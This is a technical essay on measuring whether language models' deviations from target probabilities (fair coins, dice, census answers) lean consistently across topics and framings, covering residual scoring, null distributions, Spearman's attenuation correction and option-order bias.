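# Testing whether a language model's deviations from target distributions are correlated across topics and framings

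## What a residual is, and what it can be correlated over

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment in a text. Any question with a short list of answers therefore yields a set of answer probabilities, and for some questions there is a correct set. A fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5, a fair die lands on each face with probability one sixth, and a census gives the share of households that rent. Models often miss these targets. A miss on one question is little evidence of a pattern, but misses in the same direction on questions about coins, money and medicine would suggest that the model answers as a persona, a character with the same temperament across subjects. To decide whether the misses are separate errors or signs of a persona, we need to define a miss exactly and specify what a set of misses could be correlated over.

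The question is hardest for base models. A base model is a network trained only to predict text, on a very large corpus. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has had further training, called post-training, to follow requests and reply as an assistant. Both miss known targets, though base models miss by less. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, by asking them to sample from five stated distributions, with 200 calls for each. It measured the total-variation distance between answers and target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The base models averaged 0.19 to 0.20 and the instruction-tuned models 0.34 to 0.54.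 Every base model exceeded 0.20, the threshold for failure, on both of the uneven five-way targets. These distances have no sign, so they can't show whether the misses lean in the same direction.

### What the two accounts predict

On the pure-predictor account, a base model only imitates its corpus. It may assign too much probability to heads because coin flips in the corpus come up heads too often, and too much to some census answer because people who write online differ from the population the census counted. Because these deviations have separate causes, there is no particular reason to expect them to go in the same direction.

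Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its prediction error, so training that minimises prediction error should already have made such a simple correction. They prove that calibration (agreement between confidence and accuracy) is equivalent to the absence of corrections of this kind. They assume that training finds all the easy ones, and support this with partial proofs and extensive experiments. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, while instruction-tuned models were not. If the same reasoning extends to temperament, then on the pure-predictor account a base model should not tilt every answer towards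 caution, because one small adjustment would remove the resulting error.

But the argument only covers text like the training text, and it concerns confidence averaged over many questions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) treats a match between the output probabilities and a given target distribution as a separate, distributional sense of calibration, and this is the sense a residual needs. A base model can fit its corpus perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities for a fair coin if the corpus is wrong about fair coins. The pure-predictor account therefore allows correlated residuals, but it makes a correlation unlikely if the corpus does not already contain it.

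*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the latent characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. A persona's values have to be consistent, but its behaviour can vary, since the same person writes formally at work and casually to friends. Persona and situation together predict what the speaker does. On the persona account, a model's misses should therefore lean in the same direction on average over many contexts, by amounts that vary from one context to the next.

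In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how a network might acquire such a thing. Predicting what a speaker writes next requires some model of the speaker, so training on text teaches the network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then supplies evidence about one character, the Assistant. Each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the desired reply and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is a probability distribution over versions of the Assistant, which the prompt narrows further. In the forum version of the essay, *the persona selection model*, they say they are not claiming that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across contexts. They also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. On the "operating-system"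 view, the network is a neutral simulator and any aims belong to the simulated character. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. An intermediate "router" view gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to run.

None of this gives a base model a persona of its own. *On the functional self of LLMs*, an essay that proposes research into whether post-trained models acquire a persistent character, describes a base model as something like a predictor of every process that produced its training data, with no reason to identify with any one of them. For base models, the persona account therefore needs the extra premise that a prompt which names no speaker still leads the model to simulate much the same speaker every time.

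The evidence for that premise is thin, and most of it comes from networks' internal activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that activation directions corresponding to character traits exist within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 275 character roles from three instruction-tuned models and found that the main axis separates roles like evaluator and consultant from roles like bard and ghost, with the default Assistant near one extreme. The axes were nearly identical in the base version of one of these models, Gemma 2 27B, but they were obtained by running the base model over text that the instruction-tuned version had written. A network that predicts many characters must have some internal way to tell them apart, so finding one does not show that the network defaults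 to any of them. Even for instruction-tuned models, Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties the model only loosely to its region of persona space, which is a reason to expect modest correlations where a persona does exist.

### From an answer to a residual

Let p be the probability of an answer under the target distribution and q the model's probability for the same answer. The residual is

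r = q − p.

A positive residual means that the model gives the answer too often. Some models expose q directly, as the probability of the word or label that stands for the answer. Otherwise, one draws n answers, counts the k that match, and estimates q as k/n, with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). At n = 200 and q near 0.5, that is about 0.035. For two options, the total-variation distance equals the size of the residual, so the distances that Jang and colleagues report are also residual sizes. On the fair coin, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B missed by 0.05, less than one and a half standard errors, and the instruction-tuned version missed by 0.41.

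Every residual belongs to a context, which is one topic combined with one framing. The topic is what the question is about, and the framing is how the question is put: its wording, the answer format, the order and labels of the options, and the instruction. Changing the framing can greatly change the size of the residuals even when the topic stays the same. When Jang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to sample from five simple distributions, one draw per call, the mean distance from the target was 0.52. When they asked it to write out the same distributions as probabilities, the distance was 0.03.

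Residuals from different topics are not yet comparable, because "heads" and "rents a flat" have nothing in common. They become comparable along a trait direction. Give each answer a weight for how far it expresses the trait, multiply each residual by its weight, and add up:

s = Σ w(k) r(k), over the answers k.

Suppose the trait is caution and a question has a cautious, a middling and a risky answer, with weights +1, 0 and −1. Suppose also that a survey puts the target at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A model with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 has residuals of +0.10, −0.05 and −0.05, and so a score of +0.15. A second model with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores −0.15. Both are at a total-variation distance of 0.10 from the survey, and they lean in opposite directions. (The residuals of one question always sum to zero, so adding a constant to all the weights changes nothing.)

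The analyst has to choose the weights before looking at the residuals. Suppose a model's misses on ten two-option topics are pure noise. If the analyst decides in advance which option counts as cautious on each topic, the chance that all ten misses lean towards the cautious option is 1 in 1,024. An analyst who decides after seeing the misses can always make all ten lean that way. Some topics, such as a die roll with nothing at stake, have no cautious option and add little to a test of caution.

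The direction in which a residual is scored also determines which regularities can show up. Given a target of 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o answered A on all 200 calls, and when Jang and colleagues swapped the two percentages, its single answer changed to B. Scored towards the label A, the residual goes from +0.30 to about −0.30, so the model appears to have no consistent lean. Scored towards the likelier option, the residual is about +0.30 both times, which shows a consistent lean towards whichever option is likelier, regardless of its label.

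Residuals can also be measured in log odds, the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale. A move from 0.50 to 0.55 is a change of 0.20 in log odds, and a move from 0.02 to 0.07 is a change of 1.30, though both are residuals of +0.05 in probability. Log odds therefore give more weight to misses on rare answers, where a small absolute error may be a large relative one. A conclusion that holds on only one of the two scales deserves some suspicion.

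### What varies

A correlation describes how two columns of numbers vary together from row to row. The claim "the model's misses are correlated across topics" identifies two columns, one per topic, but leaves the rows undefined. There are three sensible choices for the rows, and each gives a different quantity to estimate (estimand).

One can put models in the rows. Take many models, score each in context A and in context B, and ask whether those that lean further towards caution in A also lean further in B. Psychologists do the same with people when they correlate two questionnaires. A textbook chapter on the measurement of AI systems, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, gives the standard one-factor model for data of this shape, which in the present notation is

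s(m, c) = ν(c) + λ(c) θ(m) + ε(m, c).

Here s(m, c) is the score of model m in context c, ν(c) is a baseline that all models share in that context, θ(m) is the model's position on the common factor, λ(c) is how strongly the context reflects that factor, and ε is everything else. Because the baselines are the same for every model, they contribute nothing to the variance between models. A correlation across models can therefore detect differences in character between them, but not a character they all share. If all base models had picked up the same cautious persona from much the same web text, ν(c) would include all of that persona's effect, and the correlation across models would be zero.

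One can instead use a single model and make each row an item that appears in both contexts, so that its two residuals can be paired. For example, forty described people might each face a decision about savings and a decision about surgery, and each row would hold the model's residuals for one person on both topics. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports a within-model correlation of roughly this type. It covers ten prompted personas in three game narratives, and correlates each persona's standardised behaviour profile in one narrative with its profile in another. The most consistent persona averaged +0.44 across three models, above a threshold of +0.33 that random shuffles of the persona labels exceeded only 5% of the time. Another persona scored +0.73 in a LLaMA model and −0.15 in GPT-OSS. Even a character written into the prompt did not reliably carry over from one story to the next,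 so a low correlation for a model with no such prompt would be weak evidence that it has no persona.

The remaining option is the mean signed residual, which is an average of one model's scores over many topics rather than a correlation. The test is whether this average differs from zero by more than the spread between topics can explain. Most people who say that a model "leans the same way everywhere" mean this.

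A constant lean is different from a correlation, though the two are easy to confuse. A small table of invented numbers illustrates the difference, with each entry giving one model's score towards the cautious option on questions from four topics under two framings.

| Topic | Framing A | Framing B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Travel | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Surgery | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Food safety | +0.10 | +0.09 |

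The model leans towards caution in all eight contexts, by an average of 0.10 under each framing, but the correlation between the columns is exactly zero. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each column's mean, which here removes the entire lean and leaves only unrelated scatter of 0.01. If the rows are four models instead of four topics, with leans of 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14 that each model keeps under both framings, the correlation is 1. Each model's lean is constant in both cases, but the leans differ between rows only in the second.

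Skipping the subtraction produces the opposite mistake. The uncentred correlation of the two columns in the table, which leaves the means in, is 0.995. Zhou and colleagues had this problem with real data when they estimated how strongly training amplifies the effect of each of 57 persona attributes on a model's answers, and compared the pattern of amplification under two prompt wordings. The uncentred correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, but fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the shared mean was removed. Nearly all of the apparent similarity came from the shared mean. They wanted to know whether the pattern learned under one wording would predict answers under another, and the shared mean did not help much with that.

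The best published illustration of a mean signed residual comes from Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message in which a user offers an AI one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had the model continue the user's text from the point where the coin lands. One task was among the five that Claude Sonnet 4.5 most preferred in Anthropic's earlier tests, and the other was among the five it least preferred. In one example, where heads led to the preferred task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Pairing each preferred task with each dispreferred one, under both assignments of heads and tails, gave 50 inputs. Across these inputs, the post-trained model gave substantially more than half the probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

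The design is good because earlier tests had settled the direction, and each pair of tasks appears with both assignments of heads and tails, so a preference for the word "heads" cancels out of the mean. The same data would also support a matched-item correlation between the two assignments over the 25 pairs of tasks. The result is limited evidence against a persona in base models, because the direction tested was the Assistant's preferences, and a base model with a different temperament could lean another way and still come out at 50% here. All 50 inputs also share one topic and very nearly one framing.

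### Shared residuals without a persona

Suppose that a model's scores do lean together, by whichever of these estimands. There are several ways for that to happen.

- Noise can be shared through the target: if one survey estimate serves as p in two contexts, its sampling error enters both residuals with the same sign.
- Method variance comes from the framing or the readout, so that two topics put in the same format inherit the same push; *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes most of the variation between models on a standard personality inventory to a directional response bias.
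- Shrinkage towards uniform answers makes a model overstate every rare option, which looks like a trait wherever the options that express the trait happen to be the rare ones.
- Skewed training text over-represents some kinds of writer, and a faithful predictor will reproduce their slant on every topic they write about.
- A common factor is a single quantity that moves residuals together across contexts sharing neither topic nor framing.

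Noise that is independent from one context to the next instead pulls the observed correlation towards zero, so the true correlation may be strong even when the observed one is weak.

The persona account needs a common factor. If a model's caution disappears whenever topic and framing both change, there is no stable caution for a persona to explain. Among many models, the factor would appear as a correlation; in a single model, it would appear as a mean deviation that persists when both change. Such a factor would not establish a persona, because general capability or the training text could also produce it. Weaker models might miss in the same direction on everything. And if most writers in a corpus are cautious about most things, a pure predictor would lean cautious on unrelated topics, in any format, with no character beyond the average of those writers. *Evaluating Persona Consistency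 in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that imitate particular users. A high correlation across differently structured questionnaires indicates that the simulated user behaves as if it had a coherent set of traits, but does not establish that the imitated person has those traits. Richer persona descriptions raised consistency in that work, and one of the two explanations offered is that the descriptions had discarded individual detail, leaving a simpler character that was easier to maintain.

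## Coin flips: sampling noise, null distributions and attenuation

A fair coin is a convenient place to begin because heads has probability 0.5 by definition, so nobody has to estimate the target. A residual on a coin question therefore combines only the model's real bias and the noise from a finite number of draws. Survey targets add an error of their own. Coin flips alone can't reveal a persona, but they show how large residuals are and how much they change with the wording. They are also the simplest setting for working out what noise alone would produce.

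### How models flip coins

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families, in base and instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model 50 unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and, rather than drawing samples, directly compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model gave heads the higher probability. They then added a sentence giving the coin's chance of heads, anywhere from 0% to 100%. This had little effect on the base models, whose probability of heads stayed at roughly 60% to 80%. The instruction-tuned models matched the stated chance somewhat better, mainly at the two extremes. Across Pythia, a family of base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger models did no better.

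If a model still favors heads when the prompt contradicts that preference, the bias probably comes from the word "heads" rather than from a belief about coins. Gupta and colleagues point to one sign of this in the models' vocabularies. Some models split "tails" into two tokens, which suggests that the word was too rare in the text to get its own token.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, replaced heads and tails with 1 and 0. They stated a probability p for the answer 1, varied p over 101 values from 0 to 1, and made 100 independent calls at each value. They tested four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1 70B, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B) with four phrasings, which gave the probability of 1, the probability of 0, or both in either order. Averaged over all phrasings and values of p, each model missed by 0.20 to 0.21. The phrasing mattered more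 than the model. Llama missed by 0.25, leaning towards 1, when the prompt gave only the probability of 1, and by 0.12 under one of the phrasings that gave both. DeepSeek did best when the prompt gave only the probability of 1, and Qwen did best when it gave only the probability of 0. Asking for longer reasoning did not reliably help.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) made 1,000 independent calls to each of 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for each of 15 distributions. Ten of the 11 failed a goodness-of-fit test on every distribution. When the answer should have been 1 with probability 0.7, ten models missed by between 0.12 and 0.32. Zhao and colleagues don't report the direction of these misses, but a model that always answered 1 would miss by 0.30, so several probably answered 1 almost every time.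 Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered heads on 85% of 200 flips. On a fair-coin target, five other instruction-tuned models missed by between 0.06 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 0.50 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the same answer every time).

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* describes the same gap in Gemini and Qwen3 models, which reason correctly about a distribution but pick some outcomes too often when sampling from it. A model's lean can also change with the language of the prompt. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models produced nearly even coin flips when prompted in one language and collapsed onto one side when prompted in another.

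The studies seem to disagree on whether instruction tuning helps. Gupta and colleagues found instruction-tuned models a little better on unfair coins but generally worse on dice. Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse. On the fair coin, for example, base Mistral 7B missed by 0.11 and its instruction-tuned version by 0.34. In OLMo-2, whose makers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, the mean distance over five targets rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of post-training.

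Part of the difference may come from the prompts. Jang and colleagues showed their base models three solved examples first, and Gupta and colleagues report that as few as three example flips bring a model much closer to the target. But examples can't explain all of the difference, because Jang and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 the same three-example prompt, and the mean distance still rose from 0.20 for the base version to 0.46 for the tuned one. A more likely explanation is that instruction tuning pushes a model towards one definite answer. This would help with a coin that always lands on heads, where Gupta and colleagues saw the largest gains, but hurt with a fair coin.

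### Noise within one context

Suppose that a model matches its target exactly, so that each call returns heads with probability p. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. A single call then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent calls has variance

Var(r) = p(1 − p)/n.

The standard error in the previous section used q instead of p. An interval around a measured residual needs q because the model's own probabilities generate the draws. A test of whether the model matches the target assumes that q equals p, so it can use p. For 100 flips of a fair coin, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.05.

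Sampling noise averages out of signed residuals but not out of absolute ones. Xiao and colleagues add up the absolute residuals over their 101 values of p, and a flawless sampler with 100 draws at each value would score about 3.1 on that sum. Llama scored 19.8 on average. They reduced this to 6.1 by having a conventional random-number generator propose each 0 or 1 and asking the model only whether to accept it. The flawless sampler's 3.1 is about half of that remaining score.

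The formula also requires independent calls. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 flips in one reply, heads and tails tended to alternate, and ten separately generated lists had almost the same order. Such a list can match the target closely, but it is one constructed answer rather than 20 independent draws, so using n = 20 in the formula would give the wrong error bar.

Answers to the same question have correlated noise. One draw cannot land on two faces of a die at once, so the product of the two counts for a single draw is always zero, while the product of their averages is p(i)p(j). Hence

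Cov(r(i), r(j)) = −p(i)p(j)/n.

For n rolls of a fair die, the covariance between the proportions of any two faces is −1/(36n) and each variance is 5/(36n), so their correlation is −0.2 regardless of n. The same figure follows from the six residuals summing to zero, because an increase in one is offset by decreases in the other five that average a fifth of its size. Correlating residuals from the same question should therefore give −0.2 for a fair die and −1 for a fair coin.

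This covariance matters for trait scores, which add up several residuals from one question. With weights w, the noise variance of the score is

Var(s) = [Σ w(k)² p(k) − (Σ w(k) p(k))²]/n.

The earlier question about caution has weights of +1, 0 and −1 and a target of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The bracket is 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61, so with 200 draws the noise has a standard deviation of 0.055, and the score of +0.15 is 2.7 standard errors from zero. Wrongly treating the residuals as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.045 and a score 3.3 standard errors from zero. This overstates the evidence here because the two nonzero weights have opposite signs.

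### Two null distributions for a shared lean

A null distribution gives the values a statistic would take if some stated alternative to the hypothesis were true. A lean across topics has two natural alternatives, and testing against one can lead to a very different conclusion from testing against the other.

Under the perfect-predictor null, the model's probabilities equal the target in every context, and residuals contain nothing but sampling noise. Under the independent-bias null, the model has a real bias in every context, but the biases have separate causes, so the direction of one tells us nothing about the direction of the next. (The pure predictor of the previous section fails the perfect-predictor null wherever its corpus is wrong about the target.)

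An ordinary goodness-of-fit test uses the perfect-predictor null. For example, Zhao and colleagues asked models to write 1,000 image descriptions of a person in a coat, with men in 49.5% of them. The person was a man in 75.0% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 2.8% of Llama 4 Scout's. Both models fail the test by a wide margin, in opposite directions. A list of such failures across topics would show that a model is biased on many subjects, but not whether its biases have anything in common.

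A worked example shows how much the two nulls can differ. Suppose an analyst tests one model on 12 two-option topics, each with a target of 0.5, and draws 400 answers per topic. The analyst fixed the direction of scoring in advance, and the mean lean over the 12 topics is 0.02. Suppose also the model's real biases vary across topics with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, supply the arithmetic. They treat a benchmark score as an average over prompts, with several generated answers per prompt, and prove that its variance has two parts. One comes from random generation within each prompt and shrinks as the number of answers grows. The other comes from real differences between prompts, and more answers leave it untouched. In the present notation, for T topics with n draws each and biases of standard deviation σ, the variance of the mean lean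 is very nearly

Var(mean) = p(1 − p)/(Tn) + σ²/T.

The perfect-predictor null sets σ to zero, so the standard error is √(0.25/4,800) = 0.0072. A lean of 0.02 then gives z = 2.8, which most journals would accept as significant. The independent-bias null keeps both terms, which raises the standard error to √(0.000052 + 0.000208) = 0.0161 and lowers z to 1.2. A model with 12 unrelated biases of this size would show a mean lean of 0.02 or more in either direction about one time in five.

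Only the independent-bias null tests whether biases are shared across topics, because it already assumes that the model is biased. Even unrelated biases rarely cancel exactly across twelve topics, and an analyst using the perfect-predictor null can mistake the remainder for a common lean. At the usual 5% threshold, this happens 38% of the time with 400 draws per topic and 76% of the time with 4,000, because more draws reduce the noise but not the remaining bias. Under the independent-bias null, no number of draws could raise z above 1.4 in this example, so a higher z would require more topics.

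In practice, σ has to be estimated from the 12 scores. Their observed spread includes both bias and noise, so dividing it by √12 gives the right standard error. Because the spread is an estimate, the threshold for 12 topics is 2.2 instead of 1.96. Alternatively, one can flip the signs of the 12 scores at random. If the biases are independent and equally likely to point either way, all 4,096 patterns of signs are equally likely, and the observed mean should count as a lean only if it is extreme among the means they produce. For a correlation between two columns, the equivalent is to shuffle the rows of one column, which preserves every bias and breaks only the pairing.

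Both procedures assume that the topics are separate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts in a benchmark often share a subject or source, and so do topics. If the 12 topics are four subjects with three near-duplicates each, the effective number of topics is closer to four. And if all 12 questions have the same format, a bias towards one option label could cause the independent-bias null to be rejected even if temperament has no effect.

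### Attenuation and Spearman's correction

So far noise has been a source of false alarms. It can also hide a correlation that is really there. Let x and y be measured scores in two contexts, each the sum of a true score and independent noise. The noise in x has nothing to do with the noise in y, so it adds nothing to their covariance. But it does add to both variances, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. The observed correlation is therefore too small by a factor that depends on reliability, the share of the measured variance that is not noise:

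r(observed) = r(true) × √(R(x) R(y)).

Dividing both sides by the root gives the correction for attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published it in 1904, and *Disattenuation magic* (Del Giudice, 2024) sets out its modern form.

Suppose true residuals vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.05, around a target of 0.5. With 50 draws, the noise variance is 0.25/50 = 0.005, twice the true variance of 0.0025, so the reliability is 0.0025/0.0075 = 0.33. If both contexts are measured this way, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2. Raising the reliability to 0.8 takes 400 draws.

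| Draws per context | SD of the noise | Reliability | A true correlation of 0.6 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The right spread to assume depends on the models, and 0.05 is far too low for the five newer instruction-tuned models that Jang and colleagues tested on a fair coin. The absolute values of their residuals have a standard deviation of 0.18, and the signed residuals must vary at least as much, so 200 draws give a reliability above 0.95. Attenuation is mainly a problem for models with small biases, which are often base models.

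There are two ways to estimate the reliability. The first is to calculate the noise variance by averaging q(1 − q)/n over the models, subtract it from the observed variance, and divide the result by the observed variance. The second is repeated measurement, which psychologists use because they have no such noise formula for questionnaires. Here, that means splitting the 400 draws in each context into two halves of 200, scoring each half, and correlating the two sets of scores across models. In the example this correlation would be 0.67, which is the reliability of 200 draws. The standard formula 2r/(1 + r) converts it to 0.80 for the full 400. Spearman's own version avoids the conversion. He averaged the four correlations between a half from one context and a half from the other (here 0.40), then divided by the square root of the product of the two within-context correlations (here 0.67),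 which recovers 0.6.

Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, similarly use split samples to correct for measurement error in political traits such as ideology. Their correction assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent of each other and of the trait, and have equal variance. In their applications it strengthened some relationships by as much as 50%. They also show that two popular alternatives can do worse than no correction. One of these replaces each estimated score with random draws from its range of uncertainty, which adds noise to an already noisy measurement.

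Corrected correlations sometimes exceed 1, which no true correlation can. With 30 models, a true correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.33 in both contexts, the expected observed correlation is 0.2. But the observed value will exceed 0.33 a little under one time in four, and the corrected value will then be above 1. So a corrected value of 1.1 may be due only to sampling noise in a small sample. It may also mean that the analyst has underestimated the reliability, or that the two contexts share some noise. In any of these cases, it would be wrong to cut the value to 1 and report perfect agreement.

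The interval is more informative than the corrected value. For an observed correlation of 0.2 among 30 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.52, and correcting it by dividing by 0.33 widens it to −0.52 to 1.57. Correction does not strengthen weak evidence, because an interval that included zero before still includes it afterward. With 400 draws per context, the expected observed correlation is 0.48 and the corrected interval runs from 0.18 to 0.90.

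Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the reliability as known. With 30 models, the standard error of the observed variance is about a quarter of its value. At 50 draws, where most of that variance is noise, moving it one standard error either way gives reliabilities from 0.10 to 0.47. At 400 draws the range is only 0.73 to 0.84, so the correction is more trustworthy, though less correction is needed. A reasonable way to include this uncertainty is to bootstrap the interval, resampling the models with replacement, recomputing the correlation and both reliabilities each time, and taking the interval from the spread of the corrected values.

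### Reading the probabilities directly

Gupta and colleagues avoided sampling noise. When a model exposes its token probabilities, one can multiply the probabilities of the tokens that spell "heads", do the same for "tails", and rescale the two results to sum to 1. This involves no draws, so repeating the measurement gives the same number. The method works best for models that answer at once. Xiao and colleagues point out that if a model reasons first, the probability of the final word depends on the particular reasoning before it. The analyst then has to go back to sampling. Rescaling also discards any probability the model gave to other continuations.

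An exact readout makes the perfect-predictor null useless. Without sampling noise, it predicts residuals of exactly zero, so a heads probability of 0.501 refutes it. The independent-bias null still works because its spread doesn't come from sampling noise.

The remaining variation comes from the wording, and it can be large. When asked to flip a coin, GPT-4o missed the target by 0.35. In another test by Jang and colleagues, where the prompt asked for draws from a stated fair-coin distribution, it missed by 0.475. The difference between the two results is more than four times its standard error, so more draws would not remove it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) checks for a related effect by listing the same five options in two orders. Gupta and colleagues handled wording by averaging over their 50 sentences.

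The effect of a prompt's wording is part of what one wants to measure if the claim concerns a model's answers to that prompt, but it is error if the claim concerns a disposition that should survive rephrasing. In the second case, the reliability estimate has to count it as error. Vispoel, Morris and Kilinc make the corresponding point about people in a paper that Del Giudice reproduces. Across 20 widely used psychological scales, the usual reliability coefficients left out some sources of error, and correlations corrected with those coefficients misrepresented how the traits were related.

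Suppose that true scores vary between language models with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that each wording also shifts each model's score by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Token probabilities from a single wording would then be perfectly repeatable, but their reliability as measures of the disposition would be only 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2. Averaging over 50 wordings would raise it to 0.93. A split-half estimate can detect the problem only if the halves use different wordings. Two halves drawn under the same prompt share its effect, so their agreement overstates the measurement's reliability.

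Spearman's correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which may not hold if the same wordings appear in both contexts. A wording's effect on the model's answers then enters both scores and raises their covariance, and the correction enlarges this spurious contribution along with the rest of the correlation. At a reliability of 0.33, a spurious 0.1 in the observed correlation becomes 0.3.

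## Census questions: option order, shrinkage towards uniform and the choice of target

Questions about people's lives and opinions can reveal more about temperament than coin flips, but their targets come from surveys, and survey questions introduce new sources of correlation between residuals. The options are labelled with letters, and models favour some letters over others. The targets vary between questions, so a general tendency towards uniform answers produces a pattern in the residuals. Each target is also an estimate from a finite sample of people, who may differ from those who wrote the training text.

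### The census study

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) used 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, covering sex, health insurance, employment, income and similar facts. About 3.2 million people answered the survey, so sampling error in the targets is negligible. The study tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each prompt labelled the options A, B and so on, and ended with the word "Answer". The model's answer was the probability of each letter as the next token, rescaled so that the probabilities summed to 1.

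Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models census questions with the options in the survey's own order and measured how evenly each model spread its probability across them. They used normalised entropy, which is 1 for a uniform answer and 0 when all the probability is on one option. The content of the question hardly seemed to affect a base model's entropy. It was nearly the same for sex, which divides almost evenly in the census, as for having given birth in the past year, to which most respondents answer "no". Entropy rose steadily with model size and differed far more between models than between questions.

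They suspected a preference for particular letters. To measure it, they moved the answers around among the letters, averaged the probability of the letter A over all the orders, and subtracted the share that an even split would give:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/(number of options).

On a two-option question, A-bias ranges from −0.5, for a model that never picks A, to +0.5, for one that always does. Each answer appears as option A equally often, so a model that responded only to content would score zero. All 43 models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and similar in base and instruction-tuned models.

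In that test A always came first, so the measure mixes a preference for the letter with a preference for the position. A further experiment on older models shuffled the letters as well, and the letter usually mattered more than the position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues guessed that models favour "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label B with I, which is even more common, small models switched their preference to I. When they used letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, letter bias became somewhat less common but position bias grew substantially. One also cannot borrow a correction from research on human respondents, who tend to favour options near the top of a written list. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reversed the options and made other changes known to sway people, and the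 nine models tested generally did not follow the human pattern.

To adjust for option order, the census study averaged each answer's probability over all possible orders, or over a sample of orders for long lists of options and for OpenAI's models. After this adjustment, the base models' normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question and at every size. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but their answers were still closer on average to a uniform distribution than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the census, but they were closer to it than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

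Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.8 whatever the question. "Yes" then gets 0.8 when it stands at A and 0.2 when it stands at B, which averages to 0.5. Now suppose the model is a mixture, with weight 1 − k on the target distribution and weight k on a fixed preference among letters. Over all orders, each answer spends the same time at each letter, so the letter part averages out to uniform. The adjusted probability is

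q = (1 − k)p + ku,

where u is 1 divided by the number of options. Averaging over orders removes the direction of the letter preference but leaves a pull towards uniform with the same weight, which is what shrinkage means here. The mixture is a simplification, but other forms of letter preference have much the same effect. If the preference adds 2 to the log odds of whichever answer stands at A and subtracts 2 when it moves to B, a target of 0.9 becomes 0.99 in one order and 0.55 in the other, and averages 0.77.

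So a near-uniform adjusted answer has at least two possible explanations. The model may have no information about the population, or it may have some that is outweighed by its preference for certain option letters.

### Newer models

Results for later models are more mixed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that order and label effects were small in most of the models it tested. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which shifted 15.8 percentage points towards the first-listed option when it restated its view openly and 23.3 points towards the last-listed option under a yes/no format. A correction estimated in one format would therefore have increased the bias in the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the literature on option order and concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is still disputed. It considers shuffling the options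 the only workable remedy for models accessible solely through a text interface.

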